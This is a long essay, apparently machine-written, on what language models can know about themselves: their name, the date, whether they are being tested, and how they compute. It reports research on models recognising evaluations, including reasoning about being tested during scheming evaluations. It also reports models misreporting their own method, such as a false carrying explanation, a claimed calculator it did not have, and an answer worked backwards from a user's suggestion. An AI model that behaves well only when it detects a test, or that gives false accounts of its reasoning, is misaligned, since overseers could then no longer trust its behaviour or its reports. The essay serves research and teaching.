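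The way someone holds information matters because it affects what they do. If two hikers each think "A bear is about to attack me", both curl up and lie still. If both think that the bear is about to attack the first hiker, she curls up and the other runs for help, although they have the same information. Similarly, a professor may know for a whole day that a meeting starts at noon, but sit in his office until he thinks "It starts now" and runs down the hall.

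David Lewis (1979) went further in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. He treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so each book Lingens reads rules out some worlds he might have been living in. Lewis then imagines two gods who have ruled out every world but their own and therefore know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

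Some philosophers would reply that the gods do lack a proposition: that this very god, and not the other, lives on the tallest mountain. Lewis grants that this proposition exists, but argues that a god could know it and still not know which of the two mountains he lives on. Since the gods lack knowledge but lack no proposition, Lewis concludes that some knowledge isn't knowledge of propositions. To have such knowledge is to correctly ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

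Lingens is better off than the gods because he can look around. Suppose he sees a cracked lamp above a row of atlases, and a book convinces him that the only person looking at such a lamp is Lingens, in aisle five. Then he can work out who he is. But he has to start by knowing that *he* is looking at the lamp, which isn't in the books. Even a severe amnesiac keeps this kind of knowledge. Perry (2023) describes one called Elwood, who has forgotten who he is but knows that he himself is hungry and that the food should go into his own mouth.

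Perry and Lewis agree that description alone can't locate anyone, but they disagree about what follows from this. Perry distinguishes what someone believes from the way they believe it. Lewis thinks this works but is more complicated than it needs to be, and says that *all* belief is self-ascription. On his view, to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. Self-ascription can't be very demanding, because Lewis applies the same idea to W. V. Quine's example of a cat that wants to be on a roof, out of reach of a dog, and the cat presumably has no word for itself. So his view doesn't obviously rule out belief in a language model, though it might seem to if a model has no self to ascribe anything to.

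Lewis also denies that impersonal knowledge is defective. A pocket map with no "you are here" dot doesn't misrepresent the countryside. If he is right, a model that can't tell what day it is may still know when the French Revolution began.

### What training can settle and what it can't

Lewis also describes an insomniac who lies awake all night in much the same state of mind, wondering what time it is. He knows which night it is and that he spends all of it awake. But he can't work out whether it is two o'clock or five from a state of mind that is the same at both times.

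A model is in the amnesiac's position with respect to the date, because its weights stay fixed in ordinary use and no date stored in them could be right every day. It also can't work out from its weights alone whether it is being tested. Developers run identical weights in safety tests and in conversations with paying customers, so a stored belief that "this is a test" would be false whenever the model was talking to a customer. Any information that distinguishes the two situations has to come from the context window.

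The model's name, by contrast, is the same in every conversation, so training could store it. But most of the text used in the first stage of training was written before the model existed, and that text includes many conversations in which other assistants introduce themselves. Developers therefore have to teach the model its name after that stage or supply it in each conversation.

They usually supply it in the system prompt, a set of instructions that software places at the start of the context window. An invented one might read:

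> You are Larch 3, an assistant made by Alder. Today's date is 7 October 2026.

With this information, the assistant can sign a letter, date it, and work out that a passport issued in 2015 and valid for ten years has expired. It doesn't learn the time of day or where the user is. If the user reopens the conversation a week later and the software doesn't update the prompt, the date will be wrong. The assistant may not learn much from the name either, because Alder might have built Larch 3 on another company's model.

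The assistant also can't tell from the prompt whether the conversation is a test. Adding "This is not a test" wouldn't help, since anyone designing a realistic test would copy that line. A clock is more useful for the date. If the assistant can call a program that reads the computer's clock, it gets the right date whenever it checks, provided the clock is right.

### Whether models can say what they are

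In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in *Me, Myself, and AI*. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some test whether a model knows facts about itself, and others test whether it can recognize its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or tell whether a short text comes from a test or from real use. All sixteen models they tried did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was still far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models further trained as assistants scored higher on the dataset than the same models without that training, but not on tests of general knowledge. This is some evidence that knowing about the world and knowing one's place in it are separate in models, as they are for Lingens. The scores are out of date, since every model in the study is several generations old.

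Newer models still often get their own names wrong. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 8.0% of the replies gave the exact name, and all of those came from Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Another 56.4% were right but incomplete, most of them giving only the company or the model family, and the remaining 35.6% were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 all ten times, so a consistent answer can still be wrong. The study took the name in each request as the right answer, so if a service had substituted another model without saying so, a reply correctly naming that model would have been counted as wrong.

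Models named their family more accurately in an earlier study, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). Four models that reason before they answer named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, though never the exact model. Older models without such reasoning were much more easily confused. The two studies used different models and procedures, so they don't show that self-identification has got worse.

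Lingens reads his own biography without recognizing himself, and language models similarly tend not to recognize their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) gave ten models a set of texts and asked which of the ten had written each. Accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, and only four or five of the models ever named themselves as the author. People don't always recognize their own old prose either, but they would at least consider that they might have written it.

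The evidence a model would need to identify itself may be easy to collect from outside. Yan and colleagues mainly wanted to let a website identify the model behind an automated visitor from its answers to multiple-choice questions. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red twenty times out of twenty and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time. With ten such questions, the method identified the right model 99.0% of the time. A model with a copy of the reference table and a record of its own choices could perhaps identify itself in the same way, as Lingens could with a photograph and a mirror, but it would still have to take the record to be its own.

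### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. They asked some models directly what year it was. They also gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probabilities of the verbs that might come next. A model that puts 1960 in the past should prefer "was" to "is" or "will". The year implied by the verbs is the first year *y* for which

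p_y(past) < p_y(present or future)

In thirteen models with only the first stage of training, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. A model's default present is therefore roughly when its training data ends. The stated year is less consistent at this stage. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gave answers around 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years when asked in ten different ways. After further training, it answered 2023 every time.

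The researchers then gave a version of this model system prompts that set the current year to each year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the year in the prompt correctly in 94.6% of cases, but used verbs suited to that year in only 1.7%. When the prompt gave 2041, for instance, the model said that it was 2041 but used verbs suited to 2024. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the larger models they tried, stating the right year every time and using verbs suited to it 53.3% of the time.

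Perry's professor would be in a similar state if he agreed that the meeting was starting now but stayed in his chair, able to repeat the information without acting on it. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because many of the target years are absurd, and a person told that it's 1905 might play along without believing it. The score also counts being off by one year as a failure. For 2029, a more plausible year, the verbs did shift to match. The result still matters for checking whether a model knows the date, because asking for the date tests only one of the places where the answer should show up.

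### Whether models can recognize a test

Developers worry that a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test, so this part of self-location has attracted the most research. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. After each transcript, they put up to five questions to the model, such as whether anyone would suffer in the real world if an answer in it were subtly wrong. If v_k is 1 when the model's answer to question k points to a test and 0 when it points to real use, the transcript's score over K questions is

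P(eval) = (v_1 + … + v_K) / K

They summarized the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Needham's best result had been 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of a model carrying out tasks with tools. Larger models tend to do better, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025).

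These scores are well above chance, but they don't measure self-location. The questions are about the conversation in the transcript, not the one the model is in. The models were all being tested, whichever kind of transcript they were reading. Lingens could do equally well at judging from written accounts whether other amnesiacs were lost in libraries or museums. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, and list unprompted recognition as an open problem.

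Remarks that models make without being asked are closer to what Perry had in mind. During a test in 2024, Claude 3 Opus suggested that an out-of-place sentence might be there to check whether it was paying attention. Apollo Research, a safety organization, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own goals. It is harder to interpret a model's silence about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe of internal states could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7, but as with hidden knowledge, the model may not use that difference.

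The cues that give a test away can also mislead. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared rated real conversations as more realistic when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's side. On some benchmark tasks that imitate office work or programming, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered that the purpose was practical, but also that the exchange probably came from a test suite. Both answers may be correct, since a good test can consist of real work. As tests become more realistic, a model that correctly believes it is talking to a real customer becomes more like Henry, who was right only because he happened to be looking at the one real barn.

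### The sceptic about "I" and "now"

Cappelen and Dever, who defend language-model minds, argued in an earlier book, *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), that words like "I" and "now" have no special role in explaining thought or action. Sceptics like them compare Lingens to someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star. Philosophers call this Frege's puzzle, and it has nothing to do with the self. On this view, Lingens just hasn't connected the man in the biography with the man he calls "I". If the sceptics are right, self-location is ordinary information, like the price of a train ticket, and a system prompt can supply it.

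Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, answer that objective information alone can resolve Frege's puzzle but not Lingens's. Any reader can learn from an encyclopedia that the morning star is the evening star. But Lingens can't learn from it that he is Lingens, because any sentence that gave him this information would also give the librarian the false information that she is Lingens.

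A sceptic could point out that a model may not need an "I" at all. Suppose Alder announces that Larch 3 now answers in French, and training on the announcement makes Larch 3 do so. A third-person description has then changed what the model does. But a rival company's model may have trained on the same announcement and still answer in English. Like the two hikers, the two models have the same information, but it affects their behaviour differently. The sceptic may call this difference wiring rather than knowledge. Perry need not object strongly, since he also denies that there is an extra thought that only Hume could think.

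The sceptic is right that someone can tell a model its location, but the model must also be able to treat that information as being about itself. The version of OLMo2-1B that nearly always stated the year in its system prompt was trained on system prompts containing such a sentence. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave the same prompts to a version without that training, it stated the right year only 50.7% of the time. The same words in a letter that a user pastes in should have no such effect, because "today" in an old letter means the day someone wrote it.

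## An addition the model performs one way and explains another

A system prompt can tell a model its name and the date, but not how it has just worked out a sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, to give 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced the calculation inside the model and found that it had used a different one.

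The model had worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Haiku has the skill of adding two-digit numbers, but it seems to lack information about how it does so, and it gave a false account of its method.

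### How the researchers traced the sum

A language model calculates in layers, each passing long lists of numbers to the next. The units in a layer are hard to interpret because a single unit may respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a "replacement model" to imitate those units with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can recognize. To find out what the arithmetic features respond to, the researchers plotted each one's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

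They then drew a graph of how the active features strengthen or weaken one another and the final answer, removed the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about the real model, which they tested by interfering with that model. When they suppressed the features for the 6 at the end of 36, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept its estimate of the sum's size. When they suppressed the features for the 9 instead, it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The tests support two separate paths, but they don't show that anyone can predict a disturbed model's exact answer.

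The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in texts that don't look like sums. Haiku used it to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998.

The researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples are successes. Even in these, the graph captures a small fraction of what the model does. It also doesn't explain how the model selects the earlier words it draws on at each step. The researchers traced the answer "95", but not the explanation that came after it. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors,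 so its explanations need not match its method. That is plausible, since written explanations of such sums usually mention carrying, but a trace of the explanation would be better evidence.

Haiku also had to answer in one word, which left no room for working. A model that first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" can use those words in its next step, so the method it states may be the one it uses. Lindsey and colleagues found mixed results in some written working. When Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, its steps matched the trace. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. In another version, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku worked backwards from the suggestion and gave the cosine as 0.8.

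### What the model cannot report and what its makers cannot

People often say that nobody knows how language models do what they do, which could mean that a model can't report how it reached an answer, or that its developers can't explain it either. For 36 + 59, the developers can partly explain how the model gets its answer, but the model's own explanation is wrong. For most of the prompts the developers try, neither they nor the model can explain the answer well.

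Sometimes a model's explanation names something that did affect its answer. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and severe pain under her right ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before the word appeared in the conversation. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of a different illness.

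The developers' ignorance of how a model works is a reason for caution about relying on it, but it has little bearing on whether the model knows anything. People know their friends' faces even though nobody can fully explain how a brain recognizes a face. The model's inability to describe its own method accurately is more relevant, at least for internalists, who hold that a knower must have access to what supports her belief. But people are also poor judges of how they reach their answers.

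### People who explain themselves wrongly

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people are often mistaken about what caused their own choices. In one study, shoppers inspected four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. All four pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the stockings' position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, almost everyone denied it. In another study, people who had memorized the words "ocean" and "moon" as a pair were about twice as likely to say Tide when later asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was well known, or that their mothers used it.

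Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying a general theory of why anyone would act that way. People who only read about an experiment tended to guess the same causes the participants reported. Likewise, Haiku's explanation is the one most people would give for how somebody else did a sum.

The stocking study is less decisive than it looks because the effect of position shows up only in the totals. Many shoppers who chose the right-hand pair would have chosen it anyway, so one who denied the effect may have been right about herself. In 1998, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern found clearer evidence in individual children by giving second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. At some point a child would begin answering much faster, which showed that she had stopped calculating and was just giving the first number. Most of the children began using this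 shortcut while still saying that they had added and subtracted. They usually reported it soon afterwards, but Haiku's weights stay fixed in use, so it won't learn how it adds by doing more sums.

Philosophers also cite chick sexers, who quickly sort day-old chicks into males and females. In the usual story, these experts have no idea how they do it, and apprentices learn by guessing while a master says "right" or "wrong". In some versions, sexers believe they are using their eyes when they are really using their noses. The best-known study, by Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar in 1987, doesn't fit this story well. They interviewed a man who had sexed about 55 million chicks. He could show them where to look, and with his help they wrote a page of instructions about the shape of a small bump. Beginners sorted 18 photographs with about 60% accuracy before reading the page and 84% afterwards,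 while five professionals scored 72%.

One page is enough to put an important part of the skill into words, but not to make anyone an expert, because the photographs included difficult cases and professionals work with live chicks. Chick sexers are therefore like the nurse, who can describe most of how she places a drip but not the last change of angle.

### Mr Truetemp

The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man, Mr Truetemp, who has no explanation at all for his beliefs about the temperature. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in his head that measures the temperature accurately and gives him matching beliefs, so they are nearly always right. When he finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, he accepts the thought without checking. Lehrer held that Mr Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he has correct information but no indication that it is correct.

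Simple reliabilism implies that Mr Truetemp knows the temperature, since a reliable process produced his beliefs. Lehrer meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, and many internalists agree with him. A reliabilist can accept the result and treat the device as a new sense. Frogs can't explain how their eyes work either, and Dretske accepted that frogs know things. Alvin Goldman proposed an extra condition instead, that a belief is unjustified if the person could have used another reliable way of thinking that would have led him to give it up. Mr Truetemp ought to find it strange that he has such exact opinions about the temperature, and if he thought about it he would probably suspend judgment until he had checked a thermometer.

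People's intuitions about the case are also unstable, which makes them a weak basis for rejecting a theory of knowledge. In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found that readers were more willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature if they had just read about a man who guesses coin tosses from a special feeling, and less willing if they had just read about a chemist who had learned a fact from a good journal.

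Haiku differs from Mr Truetemp because it can give grounds for its answer. Its description of carrying is false as an account of how it got 95, but it proves that 36 + 59 = 95 and so gives a good reason to accept the sum. Epistemologists distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief *because of* those reasons. Haiku seems to have the reasons without its answer depending on them. An internalist who only requires access to good reasons could therefore say that Haiku knows the sum, provided she accepts that it has beliefs. An internalist who also requires the belief to depend on those reasons would have to disagree. That stricter requirement also casts doubt on whether most adults know that seven eights are 56, since they recall the answer and never prove it by adding up eights, though they could.

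A reliabilist only needs to know how often the model adds correctly. Deciding which sums to test is unusually easy here, because there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100 and a researcher can test them all.

Mr Truetemp could also gain a good reason to trust his hunches without learning anything about surgery. Suppose he compares them with a kitchen thermometer for a month, and they always match. He still can't explain them, but an internalist can now accept that he knows the temperature. So the problem in Lehrer's story was that Truetemp had no reason to rely on the device, not that he didn't understand it. Similarly, a model doesn't need to know how it adds in order to know a sum. It can check its answer by subtracting 59 from 95 to see whether 36 is left, or by running a short program.

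### Know-how and tacit knowledge

Gilbert Ryle thought people could have a skill without being able to describe it. He argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule first. If it did, choosing and applying that rule intelligently would require consulting another rule, and so on forever. He concluded that knowing how to do something can't consist in knowing facts. On his account, a boy knows how to play chess if he makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats, even if he can't recite the rules. By this standard, Haiku knows how to add, even though it explains its addition differently from how it performs it.

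But Ryle also distinguished know-how from habit. A person with know-how adapts to new circumstances and corrects her mistakes. Haiku uses one feature for both sums and journal dates, which is some evidence of flexibility but no evidence that it notices its own errors.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in 2001 that people often use their knowledge of a fact without first calling it to mind, as someone uses her knowledge that a door opens inwards simply by pushing it. If so, the regress never starts, and know-how can be knowledge of facts, as intellectualists hold. On this view, someone who knows how to add has a practical grasp of the fact that a certain method is a way for her to add.

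This creates a puzzle about Haiku, because it describes one way of adding but uses another when it answers in one word. Stanley and Williamson could say that Haiku has a practical grasp of the two-path method, which it can't describe. But then a system can know a fact it can't state, and it is unclear what they and Ryle still disagree about in this case. Piccinini and Hetherington, who treat factual knowledge as a kind of know-how, make a distinction that fits Haiku better. They call a representation explicit if its owner can put it into words with little computation, and implicit if doing so takes a lot of computation or is impossible. Haiku's answer, 95, is explicit, but its estimate that the sum is near 92 appears to be implicit.

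Machine-learning researchers usually mean something simpler by know-how. The doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Understanding Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Language Models* (2026) defines it as the ability to perform tasks or skills. The thesis also reports that it is still difficult to predict a model's performance from a task's instructions, so outsiders may not know what a model can do until they test it.

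Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up his view as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was a cyclist who starts to fall to one side and steers in a curve towards that side to stay upright. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. He called the cyclist's kind of knowledge tacit, and thought that all explicit knowledge depends on it.

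A falling stone also follows a rule about speed without being able to state it, but the stone knows nothing. Tacit knowledge of a rule must therefore involve more than behaviour that fits the rule. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to distinguish the two in 1990, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies it to language models. She gives the example of a network that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its answers may fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and dogs have floppy ones, but they may fit a rule about slit and round pupils equally well. The answers alone don't show which rule the network uses, if it uses either. On this account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the rule describes a structure inside the system that guides its behaviour.

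Davies set three conditions. The system's inner states must have a *semantic description*, meaning that we can say what they stand for. They must have *syntactic structure*, so that inputs with related meanings also share a physical feature that the system responds to. And the system must show *causal systematicity*, meaning that one mechanism produces all the outputs the rule covers. Davies thought neural networks don't meet these conditions. Budding argues that language models can, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do.

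Her argument is about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but the addition study is a good test of it. Haiku's answers fit both the carrying rule and the two-path method, and the trace shows that it uses the two-path method. A single feature handles 6 and 9 in both sums and journal dates, and swapping it changes the last digit as expected. This is the kind of common mechanism Davies required. If his account is right, Haiku may have tacit knowledge that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, but not of the carrying rule, even though it can state that rule.

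Polanyi and Budding don't mean quite the same thing by "tacit". For Polanyi, knowledge is tacit when the person who has it can't tell it. Budding's main test is whether an outside observer can read the rule off the system without much interpretation. If Anthropic's tools improved enough to show Haiku's method at a glance, the method would no longer be tacit in her sense, but Haiku still couldn't report it. She also mentions a stricter sense, in which nobody could describe the structure even in principle. Haiku's rule about 6 and 9 isn't tacit in that sense, because researchers have already described it.

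Davies's conditions also don't require the rule to be true. Budding notes that a model might learn the rule that doctors are men from stereotypes, and a mechanism for that rule could meet all three conditions. Tacit knowledge of this kind explains how a model behaves, but it needs something more, such as reliability, to be knowledge in the ordinary sense.

### Rules that a model states and does not follow

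A model can also state a rule correctly and then ignore it. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that this is a permanent weakness. He describes everything a chatbot does, including spelling, grammar, telling the truth, being logical and behaving ethically, as producing patterns in text that a machine can learn from enough examples. But in his view, training doesn't make a chatbot base what it does in conversation on what it says about the world or about right and wrong. He thinks this disconnect explains why chatbots make things up. He also thinks more data won't remove the disconnect, and current methods for making chatbots behave ethically can make it worse.

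Broersen deliberately uses "knowledge" in a loose sense, in which a book contains knowledge. In that sense the disconnect is hardly surprising, since a first-aid manual contains instructions it can't carry out. It is a criticism of chatbots only because they act as well as inform. His argument is philosophical, so it also needs support from experiments.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues had a model choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The best policy is to try less familiar options now and then, and a standard formula determines when. In its written reasoning, the model applied the formula correctly 87% of the time. Even when its reasoning was correct, it chose the option that looked best so far in 58% of cases and the one the formula recommended in only 21%. The gap between reasoning and choice narrowed when the researchers rewarded the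 model for good choices, which suggests that the gap isn't as permanent as Broersen believes, at least for this task.

A more direct challenge comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Claude in which training the model in what it would say changed what it did. The researchers trained it to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but they didn't train it to act on those principles. Its behaviour still improved in the original situations, where nobody interrupted it. When the researchers removed the internal patterns that this training had added, most of the improvement disappeared.

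Ryle's boy might instead recite the rules of chess but keep moving his bishop like a rook. He would then know what the rules are but not how to play. People break rules they know for other reasons too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found in a 2014 survey that professional ethicists were more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but about as likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Most people would say that the ethicists who called it wrong and ate it anyway still knew, or at least believed, that it was wrong. A model that states a rule and breaks it may likewise have the information, but its users can't count on that information to guide what the model does.

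### What models can report about themselves

One false explanation of a sum doesn't show that models can never report on themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four conditions for a genuine report. It must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. And the model must in some way register that it is in the state before saying so. Haiku's remark about carrying fails the first condition. If a model correctly calls itself a transformer (the standard type of language model) only because developers trained it to say so, its report fails the second.

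To test for genuine reports, Lindsey recorded the internal activity that goes with a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the pattern and named the word in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Adding the pattern didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias toward saying yes doesn't explain the result.

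Some failures were odd, as when the model, with "ocean" injected, denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), counts such a reply as a failure if the model says it is just having its usual thoughts about the word, because it has named the word without recognizing that anyone put it there. Even successful replies contain details that Lindsey couldn't verify, such as the claim that a thought felt unusually intense.

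He also inserted "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, and the model afterwards described the word as an accident. When he added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity as well, it described the word as intended. So the model's answer depended on its own past state, but a researcher could plant a false intention there.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the internal states that a model is able to report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes the list of numbers *h* that a model holds partway through its calculation and turns it into a list of words:

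lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here *J* is a table of numbers showing how a small change in *h* would affect the model's final layer, at the current word and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. *W* converts the result into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are those that *h* tends to make the model produce at some point, though not necessarily next.

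Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes two tests in which researchers edited these states. In the first, they asked Claude to think of a sport silently, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In the second, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

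Claude's Spanish seems much like the addition. Its skill in the language draws on information that its report about the language doesn't use, so the two can disagree. According to Anthropic, the patterns Claude can report account for less than a tenth of its internal activity, and without them it can still write fluently and recall simple facts but can hardly do any multi-step reasoning.

Some arithmetic does pass through the reportable part. When the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". Both steps have names, as pre-eclampsia does. "Somewhere near 92" and "ends in 5" are harder to put into a word, which may be why Haiku didn't report them. This is a guess, since Haiku is an older model and nobody appears to have examined 36 + 59 with the lens.

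Nisbett and Wilson thought that people can often report what is in their minds, such as what they are attending to or have decided, but not the processes that put it there. The evidence about models fits this distinction. Lindsey's model could sometimes report "dust", and Claude could report "rugby", but neither experiment required the model to explain how it does anything.

Lindsey's experiments and those of Gurnee and colleagues both come from Anthropic, which was studying its own models. The company invited outside comments on the study by Gurnee and colleagues. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is one of these comments, written by two neuroscientists known for the theory of the brain that inspired the study. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly in response to the exchange. That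 probably improved the study, but it doesn't replace having another laboratory repeat the experiments.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, it matters much less whether a model can explain how it reached a result. Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess revealed formulas to him in dreams. Other mathematicians didn't have to settle whether this was true, because they could try to prove the formulas, and they proved most of them.

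Software such as Lean can check a proof automatically once someone has written the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. The result is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a lucky guess. Even if a model gave a completely false account of how it found the proof, the proof would still be a good reason to believe the theorem. If the checker's result goes back into the context window, the assistant has that reason too, much as Mr Truetemp does once he has compared his hunches with a thermometer.

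The checker confirms only the theorem as written, so a person still has to make sure the formal statement means what everyone thinks it does. Most of what people ask models about can't be checked this way. A hatchery that doubts its chick sexers has to wait a few weeks for the cockerels to start growing combs.

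## Invented Ruby methods and the missing memory of learning

A Ruby program stops with an error if it calls a method (a named operation, such as sorting a list) that doesn't exist. In *Knowledge and memory* (2025), the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan describes asking Claude how to do something with a Ruby library and getting three nonexistent methods in a row. He wondered why Claude made them up and why he wouldn't have.

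He says that if someone had made him guess, he would have typed the same names as Claude, and so would most Ruby programmers. For example, Ruby's lists have methods called `first` and `last`, so `second` is a natural guess. Plain Ruby has no such method, although Rails, a popular set of additions to the language, does.

Sloan's explanation is that he remembers learning what he knows. When a method name occurs to him, he can feel whether it carries some trace of having been learned, even if he can't always say when or where he learned it. If he finds no trace, he treats the name as a guess and doesn't rely on it. He thinks these traces come from experiences that build on one another over time, which a language model has never had. He compares its weights to DNA, which an animal inherits rather than remembers. So the model has nothing to check a plausible name against. He predicts that invention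 will remain a huge problem until a new kind of model, in some real sense, lives in the world.

Sloan's check shows whether he has learned a method, which is different from whether the method exists. After years of using Ruby's lists, he would probably have come across `second` if it existed, so not remembering it is good evidence that it doesn't. With a library he installed yesterday, not remembering a method only shows that he should check the manual. It is also unclear what the trace is. It might be a sense of familiarity that has outlasted any memory of a particular occasion, or it might be a faint memory of such an occasion, which, unlike familiarity, requires a remembered past.

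### Sally and the broccoli

In 1999, Alvin Goldman described a woman who reads in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has come across nothing else on the subject. Goldman thinks she still knows that broccoli is healthy. If she doesn't, most people know very little, since few can name their source for the boiling point of water. Gilbert Harman had argued in 1986 that even trying to keep track of sources would be a mistake, because the records would clutter the mind.

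Goldman meant the case as an objection to internalism, since Sally can no longer find what first justified her belief. An internalist can reply that she has other support, because she seems to remember that broccoli is healthy and knows that most of what she seems to remember is true. Goldman then changes the source to a supermarket tabloid that Sally wrongly trusted. She would have the same apparent memory and the same general trust in her memory, but he denies that she would know. If he is right, whether she knows the fact depends partly on how she learned it, even though she has forgotten.

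Forgetting the article makes it harder for Sally to find out if it was wrong. If the newspaper withdraws a batch of health stories, a reader who remembered the article could check whether it was among them, but Sally has no reason to connect the announcement with broccoli. A model is in the same position when a journal retracts an article that was in its training text.

### People who learn without remembering

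In 1953, a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a man known as H.M. by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. H.M. could remember almost nothing that happened to him afterwards. In a study Brenda Milner published in 1962, he practised tracing the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. His errors fell steadily over three days, although he did not remember having tried it before. Roynard (2026) points out in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* that other patients with damage to the hippocampus can also learn new motor skills without forming new memories of facts or events.

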